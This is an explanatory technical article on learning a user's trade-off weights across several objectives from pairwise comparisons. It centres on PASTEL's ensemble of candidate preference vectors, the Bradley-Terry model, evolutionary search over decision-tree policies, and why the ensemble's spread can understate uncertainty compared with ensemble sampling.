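# Using an ensemble of preference vectors to represent uncertainty about a user's reward weights

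## Policies with several objectives and a user whose weights are unknown

An ensemble of preference vectors is a set of guesses about how much a user values each of several objectives. A system that learns to act on the user's behalf keeps such a set when the objectives are known but how the user trades them off is uncertain. For example, a wind turbine operator wants both power and a long-lasting machine, but running the turbine harder to produce more power wears out its parts sooner. The best way to run it depends on how much wear the operator will accept for each extra unit of power. Each vector in the ensemble represents a possible trade-off, and the system revises the ensemble as the operator compares different ways of running the turbine.

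Problems of this kind arise in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and receives a separate reward for each objective. Here the system knows the objectives but not the user's weights. In a related problem, the system has to infer the objectives from a user's choices. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) treats the two problems as duals.

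### Policies, features and linear utility

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. A turbine's policy, for example, might set the angle of the rotor for every wind speed and direction. Policies are hard to compare line by line, so researchers describe each one by a feature vector f, a list of d numbers, one for each objective or property the user may care about. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, by Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), each number is the policy's expected total reward on one objective, with later rewards counting for less. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, by Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), presents PASTEL, an algorithm that learns decision-tree policies while it questions a user. Its feature vectors include a tree's depth and number of leaves as well as its reward, because a person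 who has to check a policy may well care how long it is.

The preference vector, written θ, is the matching list of d weights. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the policy's utility:

utility = f · θ = f₁θ₁ + f₂θ₂ + … + f_dθ_d

Milani and colleagues give the example of a lender whose policies have two features, approval rate (weight 0.3) and fairness (weight 0.8), so the lender puts fairness ahead of approving more loans.

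A utility of this form is linear, so one more unit of a feature always adds the same amount, however much of it the policy already has and however the policy does on everything else. Hayes and colleagues note that this suits objectives that correspond to goods with market prices. Whether it suits people's values in general is less clear, but assuming it has a strong practical advantage because it leaves only d unknown numbers. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) considered utilities that can take any shape so long as they never fall when an objective improves. They proved that finding the best outcome for just two people with such utilities can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

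Suppose the turbine's operator has four policies to choose from. Each has two invented scores from 0 to 10, one for power and one for how well it limits wear on the parts. The table gives each policy's utility under three preference vectors.

| Policy | Features (power, durability) | θ = (0.8, 0.2) | θ = (0.5, 0.5) | θ = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
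| C | (8, 4) | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| D | (5.5, 5.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

An operator who cares mostly about power should get A, one who cares mostly about durability should get B, and one who weighs the two equally should get C.

### The Pareto front

A fifth policy has features (7, 3). Policy C scores one point higher on both power and durability, so its utility is higher by θ₁ + θ₂. This is a gain for anyone who values both features, so the system can discard the fifth policy without knowing the operator's weights.

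One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies. A, B, C and D make up the front here, because switching between any two of them improves one feature and worsens the other. This definition applies when more is better on every feature, so the system has to flip the sign of any feature where less is better, as Zilberstein and colleagues do with the number of miles a donor heart travels.

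Policy D is on the Pareto front, but no linear weights make it the best policy. If the weights are (w, 1 − w), where w is the weight on power, D has a higher utility than C only when w is below 0.375 and a higher utility than B only when w is above 0.45. No value of w satisfies both conditions. Hayes and colleagues use the term convex hull for the policies that are best under at least one set of linear weights, so D is outside the convex hull. An operator who judged every policy by its lower score would choose D, but no linear utility function can represent that operator's preferences.

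### Why not ask for the weights?

Eliminating the one dominated policy leaves four. Choosing among them requires the weights, and the obvious way to get those is to ask the operator for two numbers.

A weight measures how much one unit of a feature adds to utility, so changing the units changes the correct weight. Decision analysts often rescale each attribute so that its worst available level counts as 0 and its best as 1. The weight should then grow with the distance between worst and best. If every available policy produced nearly the same power, power should hardly affect the choice, however much the operator cares about electricity. But when von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, they found that subjects adjusted their weights less than the theory requires, under both of the methods they tried.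 Fischer (1995) found that the range had no effect on people's weights when they stated the importance of each attribute directly. Methods that made them think about concrete trade-offs led to more adjustment, but still not enough.

Experts also struggle to set reward weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. They watched 15 pairs of video clips in which a domain expert had marked the better landing, then tuned the weights to agree with the expert. Six of them also saw a running score of how well their weights matched the expert's choices. Those six changed the weights 44 times on average, and the other five changed them 50 times.

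The final weights varied widely. The weight on a safe landing ranged from 5 to 10,000, and differences in overall scale don't explain the spread, because some participants penalized a crash as heavily as they rewarded a safe landing, while one gave crashes no weight. When Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on the 11 reward functions, five of the functions produced agents that never touched down on the pad. The study is small, and the participants were encoding someone else's preferences. Still, their difficulty was in turning preferences into numbers, which a user who has to state weights must also do.

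### Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

With a pairwise comparison, the user can skip that step. The system shows two options and asks which one the user prefers. Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people such questions about the US system for allocating donor hearts. In one, option B offered 10.4 years of life gained per donor against 9.7 for option A, and 67.4% of waiting patients survived the year against 53.5%. B was also slightly better for biologically disadvantaged patients and moved hearts over shorter distances. But it gave transplants to fewer of the patients on the list, and to fewer of those from disadvantaged communities (57.2% against 62.6%). Participants could choose A, choose B or answer that it was too close to call. The choice isn't easy, but participants don't have to decide how many miles a percentage point of survival is worth.

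Answers to such questions are noisy. People misread, waver and contradict themselves, most of all when the options are nearly equal. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 to rate the strength of players and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. In the form that Milani and colleagues use, the probability that a user prefers policy i to policy j is

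P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (f_i · θ − f_j · θ)))

When the two utilities are equal, the probability is one half. As the advantage of i grows, the probability climbs towards 1.

The inverse temperature β controls how fast this probability rises with the difference in utility, so a larger β means less noisy answers. For an operator with weights (0.5, 0.5), for example, C has utility 6 and A has utility 5. With β = 1, the operator picks C over A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and so gives the "wrong" answer more than a quarter of the time. The probability is only 0.52 with β = 0.1, hardly better than a coin toss, but it rises to 0.95 with β = 3, and with β = 10 the operator almost never errs.

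The formula depends only on the difference between the utilities, which equals θ · (f_i − f_j). Any feature that has the same value under both policies cancels, so the answer gives no direct information about that feature's weight.

### Direction and length

Multiplying both of the operator's weights by three, from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.5), triples every utility and leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, therefore treat only the direction of the weight vector as meaningful and fix its length at 1. Zilberstein and colleagues sometimes fix the length at 1 and sometimes make the weights sum to 1, which leaves the direction unchanged. Either way, the system has d − 1 numbers to learn for d objectives, so with two objectives it needs only w.

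Length does matter in the Bradley-Terry formula, because longer vectors produce larger differences in utility and so more decisive answers, but raising β has the same effect. An operator with θ = (1.5, 1.5) and β = 1 chooses C over A with probability 0.95, and so does an operator with θ = (0.5, 0.5) and β = 3. The two would answer every question with the same probabilities, because the formula contains only the product of β and θ. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish a user with large weights and noisy judgement from one with small weights and consistent judgement. Fixing either the scale of θ or the value of β by convention removes the ambiguity. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which infers weights to personalize language models, requires the weights to sum to 1 and then estimates the noise separately.

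### What a few answers leave open

Suppose the operator has answered two questions, preferring C to D and C to A. Assume for now that the answers contain no noise. The first answer means that w is above 0.375, and the second means that it is below 0.667. In Shi and Knox's geometric description, each answer cuts the space of weights along a plane through the origin, and the true weights lie in the region that remains after all the cuts. After two answers, that region still contains (0.4, 0.6), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), which do not all lead to the same choice. C is the best policy under the last two, but under (0.4, 0.6), B has a utility of 6 and C has a utility of 5.6.

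When answers are noisy, the region has no sharp boundary. With β = 3, the probability that an operator would give this pair of answers is 0.78 for weights (0.5, 0.5), 0.72 for (0.6, 0.4), 0.57 for (0.4, 0.6), and 0.29 for (0.3, 0.7), which the noise-free reading excludes. Two answers are therefore weak evidence for telling these operators apart.

More answers help only if they concern the relevant trade-offs. Suppose the operator also cares about how loud the turbine is, but every policy in the questions is equally loud. A hundred answers would determine the balance between power and durability but provide no direct evidence about the weight on loudness. Shen and colleagues prove this in general: comparisons carry no direct information about directions in which the options never differed, so the number of answers alone does not determine how much uncertainty remains. Having many objectives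 makes this problem worse. Their tasks have between 16 and 29 objectives, and in simulations with 10 and 25 answers, the plausible ranges for the weights (scaled by the noise level) were about as wide as the ranges assumed before any questions were asked.

A system can still produce a point estimate, a single preference vector that it uses as if it were the true one. After the operator's two answers, (0.5, 0.5) is a sensible estimate, and it leads the system to recommend C, which may be right. But the system would store the same two numbers after two hundred answers that all pointed to equal weights, so the estimate doesn't show how much evidence supports it. It also doesn't show that B could still be the best policy, or that an error-free answer to a question comparing B and C would settle which policy the operator should get.

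## How a system learns policies while keeping several candidates

Each preference vector in the ensemble of PASTEL (Preference Aligned Selection of Trees via Evolutionary Learning) is a candidate for the user's true weights. Milani and colleagues used three candidates in their experiments. Unlike a film recommender, which can only rank existing films, PASTEL can build new policies to fit the user's answers so far. It therefore alternates between querying the user and building policies. Each answer changes the candidates, which then determine the policies it builds next.

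Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, argue against the simpler approach of building the whole Pareto front first and questioning the user afterwards. Approximating the full front takes a lot of computation, and the user then has to choose from a large set. With many objectives, nearly every solution is Pareto-optimal. Asking for all preferences in advance is also risky, because users who don't yet know which trade-offs are possible may give misleading answers. Researchers have combined evolutionary search with pairwise questions since at least 2003, and Quadt and colleagues list several methods that kept a set of utility functions, the earliest from 2015. Milani and colleagues describe PASTEL as the first algorithm to use preference feedback in training interpretable reinforcement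 learning policies, meaning policies whose workings a person can read.

### PASTEL's loop

A run has a fixed number of questions, T, which is 20 or 40 in the experiments. Steps 1 to 3 happen once, steps 4 to 9 repeat for every question, and step 10 ends the run.

1. PASTEL creates N different candidates. It has no answers to base them on yet.
2. It trains an expert by ordinary reinforcement learning. The task and its reward go in, and a policy that earns a high reward comes out. Such experts are often neural networks, which are hard to read.
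3. It uses the expert to produce an initial population of decision trees, and computes a feature vector for each tree.
4. It takes the current population and removes the dominated policies.
5. From the remaining policies and the N candidates, it picks two policies whose comparison should be informative.
6. The user sees the two policies and chooses one. The output is a single 0 or 1.
7. PASTEL uses that answer and the two feature vectors to adjust every candidate, which gives N revised candidates.
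8. It runs one evolutionary search per revised candidate. Each search starts with the initial population from step 3 and returns a new population of trees that suit its candidate.
9. It pools the N populations, and the pool becomes the current population for the next question.
10. After the last round, it scores the policies in the pool under every candidate, and the candidates' votes settle which policy it recommends.

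The first question compares two trees from the initial population, because no search has run yet. The last round of searches runs after the final answer, so PASTEL can recommend a tree the user has never seen.

The pseudocode for step 9 replaces the whole pool in every round. In the accompanying text, Milani and colleagues instead describe a growing Pareto front, to which each search adds its best policy unless a policy already there dominates it. If a search fails to find a good tree from an earlier round again, the growing front would still contain that tree, but the replaced pool would not.

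### From a tree to a feature vector

A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of tests to the agent's inputs. In CartPole, one of the two tasks in the experiments, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. Its inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A small tree might first test whether the pole leans to the right. If it doesn't, the agent pushes left. If it does, the tree then tests whether the pole is already swinging back quickly, and the agent pushes left if it is and right if it isn't.

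Milani and colleagues describe each CartPole tree by four numbers: its reward, its depth (the largest number of tests on any path), its number of leaves (the end points, where the tree gives an action) and a flag that equals 1 if the tree ever tests a particular input. If the small tree earns an average reward of 180 and the flag is for the cart's position, its feature vector is (180, 2, 3, 0). In PotholeWorld, a driving task in which the agent changes lanes to avoid potholes, the flag records whether the tree ever takes a particular action.

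Reward in CartPole ranges from 0 to 500 and the number of leaves from 1 to 1,024, while the flag is either 0 or 1. A user who cares about the flag therefore needs to give it a much larger weight, unless the features are put on a common scale.

The method also assumes that the features capture everything about a policy that matters to the user. If they do, they can make up for some of the limits of a linear utility. For example, a user might mind depth only when a tree has more than four levels. No single weight on depth can express that, but a linear utility can if it includes a feature that equals 1 for trees of up to four levels and 0 for deeper ones.

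### Why ordinary reward can't carry these features

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives rewards as it acts. In CartPole, for example, it gets a point for each time step the pole stays up, so a learning algorithm can trace a low score to particular situations and change what the agent does in them. The number of leaves stays the same at every time step, whatever the agent does, so the algorithm can't trace it to particular actions.

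Splitting a limit on the whole tree into limits on its parts can rule out trees the user would accept. If the user wants at most eight leaves and each side of the first test is limited to four, the system can't consider a tree with two leaves on one side and six on the other. Depth is awkward to split because it depends only on the longest path, so an extra test on a short path may not increase it. Milani and colleagues make the same point about fairness, which people generally measure as an average over all the paths through a policy.

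PASTEL therefore scores complete trees. It also can't improve them by following a gradient, as one would with a neural network, because a small change to a test's threshold either leaves an action unchanged or switches it to a different one. Other researchers have trained "soft" trees with smooth tests, but according to Milani and colleagues, these lose a lot of performance when converted into ordinary trees. An evolutionary search needs only a score for each tree, which f · θ provides.

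### The first population

PASTEL uses a modified version of the VIPER algorithm to produce competent trees for its search to start from. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER to produce policies whose safety properties a computer can check. VIPER trains a tree to imitate the expert. In each iteration, it runs the latest tree (or the expert, in the first iteration), looks up what the expert would do in every situation reached, adds these examples to its data and trains a new tree on all the data. Running the tree is useful because its mistakes lead to situations that the expert never gets into, and the next tree has to learn how to recover from those situations.

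VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. It measures this loss as the difference between the expert's expected reward and the expected reward after the worst available action. Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with a small constructed task. An algorithm that only counted disagreements with the expert would choose a policy that disagrees in very few situations but earns nothing over one that disagrees far more often but earns almost the maximum.

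The original VIPER returns the best tree from all its iterations. PASTEL keeps every tree and repeats the procedure with several depth limits to get a more varied population. These trees may differ a lot in size, but they all imitate one expert that was trained only for reward. The search, rather than the training of the trees, has to account for users who would give up some reward for something else.

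### One evolutionary search per candidate

*Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025) places this kind of search between greedy methods, which add whichever test looks best at the moment, and exact methods, which look for the best possible tree. PASTEL's version improves a population of trees over G generations, using each tree's utility under one candidate θ as its fitness.

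The search chooses a parent by drawing P trees at random and taking the fittest, which is called tournament selection. A mediocre tree can still become a parent if the others in its tournament are worse, though this happens less often when P is large.

The search then swaps parts of two parent trees with a fixed probability. It picks a node in the trees and exchanges everything below it, which produces two new trees. If one parent works well when the pole leans left and the other when it leans right, the swap may by chance produce a tree that works well in both cases.

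The new trees also go through mutation at randomly selected nodes, in one of three forms:

- Random mutation replaces the node with a new one that has a random test or a random action.
- Subtree rebuilding collects the training examples that reach the node and regrows everything below it by imitation learning.
- Subtree removal replaces everything below the node with a single action.

These changes affect the features differently. Removal makes a tree smaller but often lowers its reward, while rebuilding makes part of the tree behave more like the expert again. The search applies all three forms of mutation at preset frequencies, regardless of the candidate's weights. It uses the weights afterwards, in the fitness calculation that determines which of the changed trees become parents. Without mutation, the population could settle too early on trees that are only better than their close relatives.

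Each new tree needs a feature vector before it can be compared with the others. Depth and leaves are quick to count, but estimating reward means running the policy in the environment, and a search produces many policies. PASTEL saves time by allocating runs with a rule based on upper confidence bounds, a standard way of directing effort to the options that could still turn out to be good, so it measures some trees more precisely than others.

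### Where different candidates lead

Suppose the turbine's policies are decision trees, and the system has three candidate preference vectors, (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6). The operator preferred C to D and C to A, and all three candidates fit both answers. The searches start from trees A, B, C and D, and crossover and mutation can produce three new trees, E, F and G. The table gives the fitness of each tree under each candidate.

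| Policy | Features (power, durability) | θ = (0.6, 0.4) | θ = (0.5, 0.5) | θ = (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| C | (8, 4) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| D | (5.5, 5.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| E | (9.5, 2.5) | 6.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| F | (6.5, 6) | 6.3 | 6.25 | 6.2 |
| G | (3, 9) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

E wins every tournament it enters under (0.6, 0.4), so the search for those weights breeds from E and moves towards power. G likewise wins every tournament it enters under (0.4, 0.6), so the search for those weights breeds from G and moves towards durability. The search for (0.5, 0.5) stays near F. After pooling, the system has all three new trees. D drops out because F dominates it. C was the best of the original four for an operator with equal weights, but it is no longer the best policy under any weights.

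A system with the point estimate (0.5, 0.5) would run only the search that favours F. If the operator's true weights were (0.4, 0.6), F would give a utility of 6.2 when 6.6 was possible. The system would also be less likely to have a good question to ask. Asking the operator to compare E and G separates the candidates well, since E leads by 1.3 under (0.6, 0.4) and trails by 1.3 under (0.4, 0.6), but the system can only ask this if it has both trees.

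A single search might still keep E or G by luck because it returns a whole population, although its tournaments make this less likely. PASTEL's extra searches are useful only while the candidates differ, because once they agree, it does much the same work N times.

If the search restarts from the initial population, a candidate whose weights have changed a lot doesn't inherit trees bred for its old weights, but the search must find good trees again even for a candidate whose weights have barely changed. *Q-Pensieve* (2022) identifies a similar weakness in methods that update a separate policy for each weight vector. These methods waste data because the policies don't share knowledge.

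Milani and colleagues say one search takes about a minute. The searches within a round can run in parallel, so searching after each of 20 answers would take about 20 minutes. Their reported time for a run of 20 questions is around five minutes, probably because they space the searches out instead of searching after every answer.

### One policy that takes the weights as an input

The system can avoid repeated searches by training a single policy that takes the preference vector as an extra input. According to *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), this approach goes back at least to 2011. *PCHC* (2026) uses it to train a humanoid robot, adding randomly drawn weight vectors to the robot's observations. The network learns to act differently for different weights, and a designer can change them later without retraining. Likewise, when a candidate vector changes, the system can give the same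 policy the new values.

A policy that takes preference weights as input does not always respond to them in the intended direction. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) trained such policies on three games, each with three objectives. They ran the policies under 30 weight vectors and calculated the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the reward earned on it. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brought a higher reward. In Tetris, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, one objective reached 0.96, but the correlation was −0.16 for food and −0.66 for an objective labelled "corpse", so putting more weight on "corpse" tended to lower the reward earned on it. Standard measures of quality did not reliably reveal the problem, and on some of them, policies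 that ignored the weights scored as well or better.

A system that measured each policy's features before showing it to the user would detect such a reversal. But it would still lack a suitable policy for the candidate, and could get one only through more training.

The network also has to learn good behaviour for every possible weight vector from the same pool of experience. A popular way to get more out of that experience is hindsight relabeling, which stores each episode as if the agent had been asked for the trade-off it happened to achieve. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that this made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and environment and improved them in one. The agents had concentrated on the few trade-offs they often reached and neglected the rest.

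Bonin and colleagues count a weight vector as abandoned if the policy delivers less than 90% of the baseline's utility for that vector. Moving the stored weights only a quarter of the way towards the achieved trade-off cut the share of abandoned vectors from 69% to 6%. Abandoned vectors are a particular problem for an ensemble because its candidates are meant to be far apart early on, so the policy must perform well across much of the weight space.

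### Routed ensembles

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) takes the weights as input but uses them to choose from a small set of policies, three in most experiments. Its "ensemble" is this set of policies, whereas PASTEL's is a set of preference vectors. During training, the algorithm draws a weight vector, collects episodes and estimates how well each policy would do under those weights. It assigns each episode to the policy with the highest score. Each policy learns only from the episodes assigned to it, so the policies gradually specialize in different trade-offs.

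Afterwards, the system picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the given weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that no mixture of the policies can do better, because a mixture's utility is an average of its members' utilities. If the turbine ran A half the time and C the other half, its features would average (9, 2). For an operator with equal weights, that mixture has a utility of 5.5, compared with 6 for C alone.

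When the candidates change, the system needs very little computation to update. With three policies and three candidates, it recalculates nine weighted sums. However, it can only choose among the stored policies. If those were A, B and C, the candidates (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) would both get C and (0.4, 0.6) would get B, but none of them would get E, F or G.

How much this matters depends on how many different policies are optimal across the possible weights. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely mixtures of a few stored policies could match the optimal behaviour for various weights. In a small task with many distinct trade-offs, the average error was 0.186 with three policies and 0.00015 with 21. More policies did not always help in practice, perhaps because each one then learns from fewer episodes. In tests of two to five policies on three simulated robots, two robots did best with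 three policies and the other did best with five.

Most of the computation happens before the first question. Training for the robot tasks and some simpler games took about 72 hours in total on one processor. PASTEL also trains an expert in advance, but it does much of its work while the user is waiting. Doing the work in advance is appealing when a user's candidates will change 20 or 40 times.

Neither alternative works directly with PASTEL's features, though, because both train on a separate reward for each objective at every time step, and a tree's depth or number of leaves doesn't provide one. The routing rule would work with trees, since it only compares utilities. A designer could store a large collection of trees with their feature vectors and rescore them whenever a candidate preference vector changed, which amounts to running PASTEL without its evolutionary search. But the collection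 would need to contain a good tree for the user before the first question.

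## How answers move the candidates and what their spread measures

When the user picks one of two policies, PASTEL uses that answer to update every candidate with the same short formula, so the candidates draw closer together as the questions go on. Under this formula, they can converge long before the answers justify it, so their remaining spread can understate how uncertain the system should still be about the user's weights.

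### One update

Write x for the feature vector of the first policy minus that of the second. Let o be 1 if the user chose the first policy and 0 if the user chose the second. Milani and colleagues revise each candidate θ as follows:

new θ = θ + α (o − σ(θ · x)) x

Here α is the learning rate, a small positive number, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function. The term σ(θ · x) is the Bradley-Terry probability, with β = 1, that a user with weights θ would choose the first policy. The bracketed term is therefore the error in the candidate's prediction. A candidate that gave the user's choice a probability of 0.05 moves 19 times as far as one that gave it a probability of 0.95. Candidates always move along x, so the weight on a feature that both policies share stays the same.

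Suppose the turbine's operator compares E, with features (9.5, 2.5), and G, with features (3, 9), so that x = (6.5, −6.5). The learning rate is 0.02. For the candidate (0.6, 0.4), θ · x is 1.3, so the predicted probability of choosing E is 0.79. If the operator chooses G, then o = 0 and the candidate changes by 0.02 × (−0.79) × (6.5, −6.5), or about (−0.10, 0.10). The table shows all three candidates and both possible answers.

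| Candidate | Probability of choosing E | If the operator chooses G | If the operator chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.79 | (0.498, 0.502) | (0.628, 0.372) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | (0.435, 0.565) | (0.565, 0.435) |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.21 | (0.372, 0.628) | (0.502, 0.498) |

The weights still add up to 1 only because E's lead in power happens to equal G's lead in durability. In general, the formula can change a candidate's length. It also contains no β, so only a candidate's length can account for the user's β. If a user answers with β = 10, as the simulated users in Milani and colleagues' main experiment do, the candidates that best predict the answers are ten times as long as the user's own weight vector. The extra length affects how fast the candidates converge.

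### The answer cancels out of the spread

In the table, the first and last candidates start 0.2 apart in their weight on power and end 0.126 apart, whether the operator chooses G or E. This follows from the update formula, although Milani and colleagues do not give the derivation.

Take two candidates, θ₁ and θ₂, and write δ for θ₁ − θ₂. Subtracting one update from the other removes o, because both candidates receive the same answer:

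new δ = δ − α (σ(θ₁ · x) − σ(θ₂ · x)) x

The logistic function is smooth, so the difference between two of its values equals the difference between the two inputs times the slope s at some point between them. The inputs differ by δ · x, so

new δ = δ − α s (δ · x) x

δ is the sum of a part along x and a part perpendicular to x. The update multiplies the part along x by 1 − α s |x|², where |x|² is the sum of the squared feature differences, and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. In the turbine example, |x|² is 84.5 and s is 0.22, so the factor is 0.63 and the difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.126.

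The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, so the difference between two candidates can't grow as long as α |x|² is below 8. Larger steps can overshoot and leave the candidates further apart. This matters for PASTEL's features because two CartPole trees that differ by 500 leaves have an |x|² of at least 250,000. α would have to be below 0.000032 to guarantee that the difference doesn't grow. At that learning rate, a question about two trees that differ only in the flag would shrink the difference between the candidates' flag weights by less than a thousandth of one percent. This is another reason to put the features on a common scale.

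With suitable steps, the spread shows which trade-offs the questions have covered. For example, if all the turbine policies are equally loud, the candidates' weights on loudness rightly stay as spread out as they were at the start, however many answers the operator gives. The same applies to combinations of features. Deeper trees tend to have more leaves, so a run may contain few questions that require a choice between depth and leaves, and the candidates will then still differ on that trade-off.

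The spread does not measure whether the user's answers were consistent, because a careful answer and an accidental one shrink it equally. Answers affect later shrinking only indirectly, by moving the candidates to where the logistic curve is steeper or flatter. The curve's slope is 0.25 where the predicted probability is 0.5, but only about 0.01 where the probability is 0.99. Consistent answers push the candidates towards confident predictions, which slows their convergence. If the user answers at random, the predictions stay near one half and the candidates tend to agree sooner, even though the answers reflect no preference.

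### Agreement without accuracy

Milani and colleagues expect the candidates to end up with similar policies because they all learn from the same data. Suppose all three turbine candidates have reached the operator's true weights, (0.5, 0.5). The operator is then equally likely to choose E or G, and depending on the answer, the next update moves all three candidates to either (0.565, 0.435) or (0.435, 0.565). Their spread stays at zero even though they are now all wrong.

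Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, analysed this kind of learning with a constant learning rate. They showed that the starting point's influence on the estimate fades exponentially fast, but the estimate keeps oscillating around a fixed average. The typical size of the oscillation is proportional to the square root of the learning rate. Their analysis assumes that the data are independent draws and, for logistic regression, that the weights stay within a bounded region. PASTEL uses the candidates to help pick its questions, so the theory fits only loosely, but it still describes how the candidates lose their initial differences and then fluctuate together.

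A lower learning rate reduces the wandering and slows convergence, but it doesn't make the spread fall at the rate that evidence accumulates. When the same trade-off recurs, the formula multiplies the remaining disagreement by a similar factor each time, so the disagreement shrinks geometrically. A posterior distribution narrows more slowly. In the linear model that Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022) study in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, each repeat of the same observation adds the same amount to the posterior's precision, the reciprocal of its variance. The standard deviation therefore falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of repeats.

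The next table compares the two, both starting from 100%. The middle column assumes a factor of 0.9 per question. The last column assumes each answer adds a tenth of the system's initial precision.

| Number of repeats | Remaining difference between two candidates | Remaining posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 71% |
| 20 | 12% | 58% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 45% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 30% |

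After 40 repeats, the difference is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, of its original size. The posterior has five times its initial precision, so its standard deviation is 1/√5, or 45%, of what it was. The candidates' spread would therefore be about 30 times too narrow.

This problem is milder in PASTEL because its questions vary. If 40 questions covered four independent trade-offs equally, each trade-off would come up ten times. With the same assumed factor, the spread would be about half as wide as it should be. Its severity in a real run depends on the learning rate, the scale of the features and how the questions divide among the trade-offs.

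### Separate starting points and separate noise

The candidates converge too fast because they share all their data, including its errors. If a user leans towards durability by mistake, every candidate shifts the same way. Ensemble sampling, a method for choosing actions under uncertainty, avoids this by giving each candidate a slightly different version of the data. In *Ensemble Sampling*, Lu and Van Roy (2017) start each candidate at a separate random draw from the prior, the distribution the system assumes before it has any data. They then add different random noise to each new observation for each candidate. This noise stays fixed once drawn, so the candidates' data sets remain different as observations accumulate.

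An example with a single unknown weight shows why both sources of randomness are necessary. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the system receives numerical measurements of the weight with noise variance 10. Each measurement then adds a tenth of the prior precision, as in the table above. After 40 measurements, a candidate that started at θ₀ and added noise w₁, …, w₄₀ to the measurements y₁, …, y₄₀ has the value

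θ = (θ₀ + 0.1 × [(y₁ + w₁) + … + (y₄₀ + w₄₀)]) / 5

All candidates share the measurements, so these contribute nothing to the spread. The starting points have variance 1, and dividing them by 5 reduces this to 1/25, or 0.04. Each noise term has variance 10, and multiplying the term by 0.1 reduces this to 0.1. The sum of the 40 terms has variance 4, and dividing the sum by 5 reduces this to 0.16. The total is 0.20, exactly the posterior variance.

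Without the added noise, only the variance of 0.04 from the starting points would remain, so the standard deviation among the candidates would be 0.2 when it should be 0.45. PASTEL has the same problem, and its constant learning rate makes the starting points fade even faster. Without the random starting points, the variance would be 0.16 and the standard deviation 0.4, which is nearly right after 40 measurements. But the candidates would be identical before the first measurement, and they would stay identical on any weight the system hadn't measured.

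The same argument works for any number of weights. Let A be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the observations, y the list of observed values and v the noise variance. Let Σ₀ be the prior covariance, the matrix that records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. In Bayesian linear regression, the posterior covariance is

Σ = (Σ₀⁻¹ + AᵀA / v)⁻¹

and a candidate with starting point θ₀ and noise w has the value

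θ = Σ (Σ₀⁻¹θ₀ + Aᵀ(y + w) / v)

Given the data, only θ₀ and w vary from one candidate to another. Their covariances are Σ₀ and v times the identity matrix, so the covariance of θ is

Σ (Σ₀⁻¹Σ₀Σ₀⁻¹ + AᵀA / v) Σ = Σ (Σ₀⁻¹ + AᵀA / v) Σ = Σ Σ⁻¹ Σ = Σ

The added noise has mean zero, so the candidates are also centred on the posterior mean. Lu and Van Roy conclude that each candidate is an independent draw from the posterior. The idea is older than ensemble sampling. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses it under the name "sample-then-optimise" and credits it to Papandreou and Yuille (2010).

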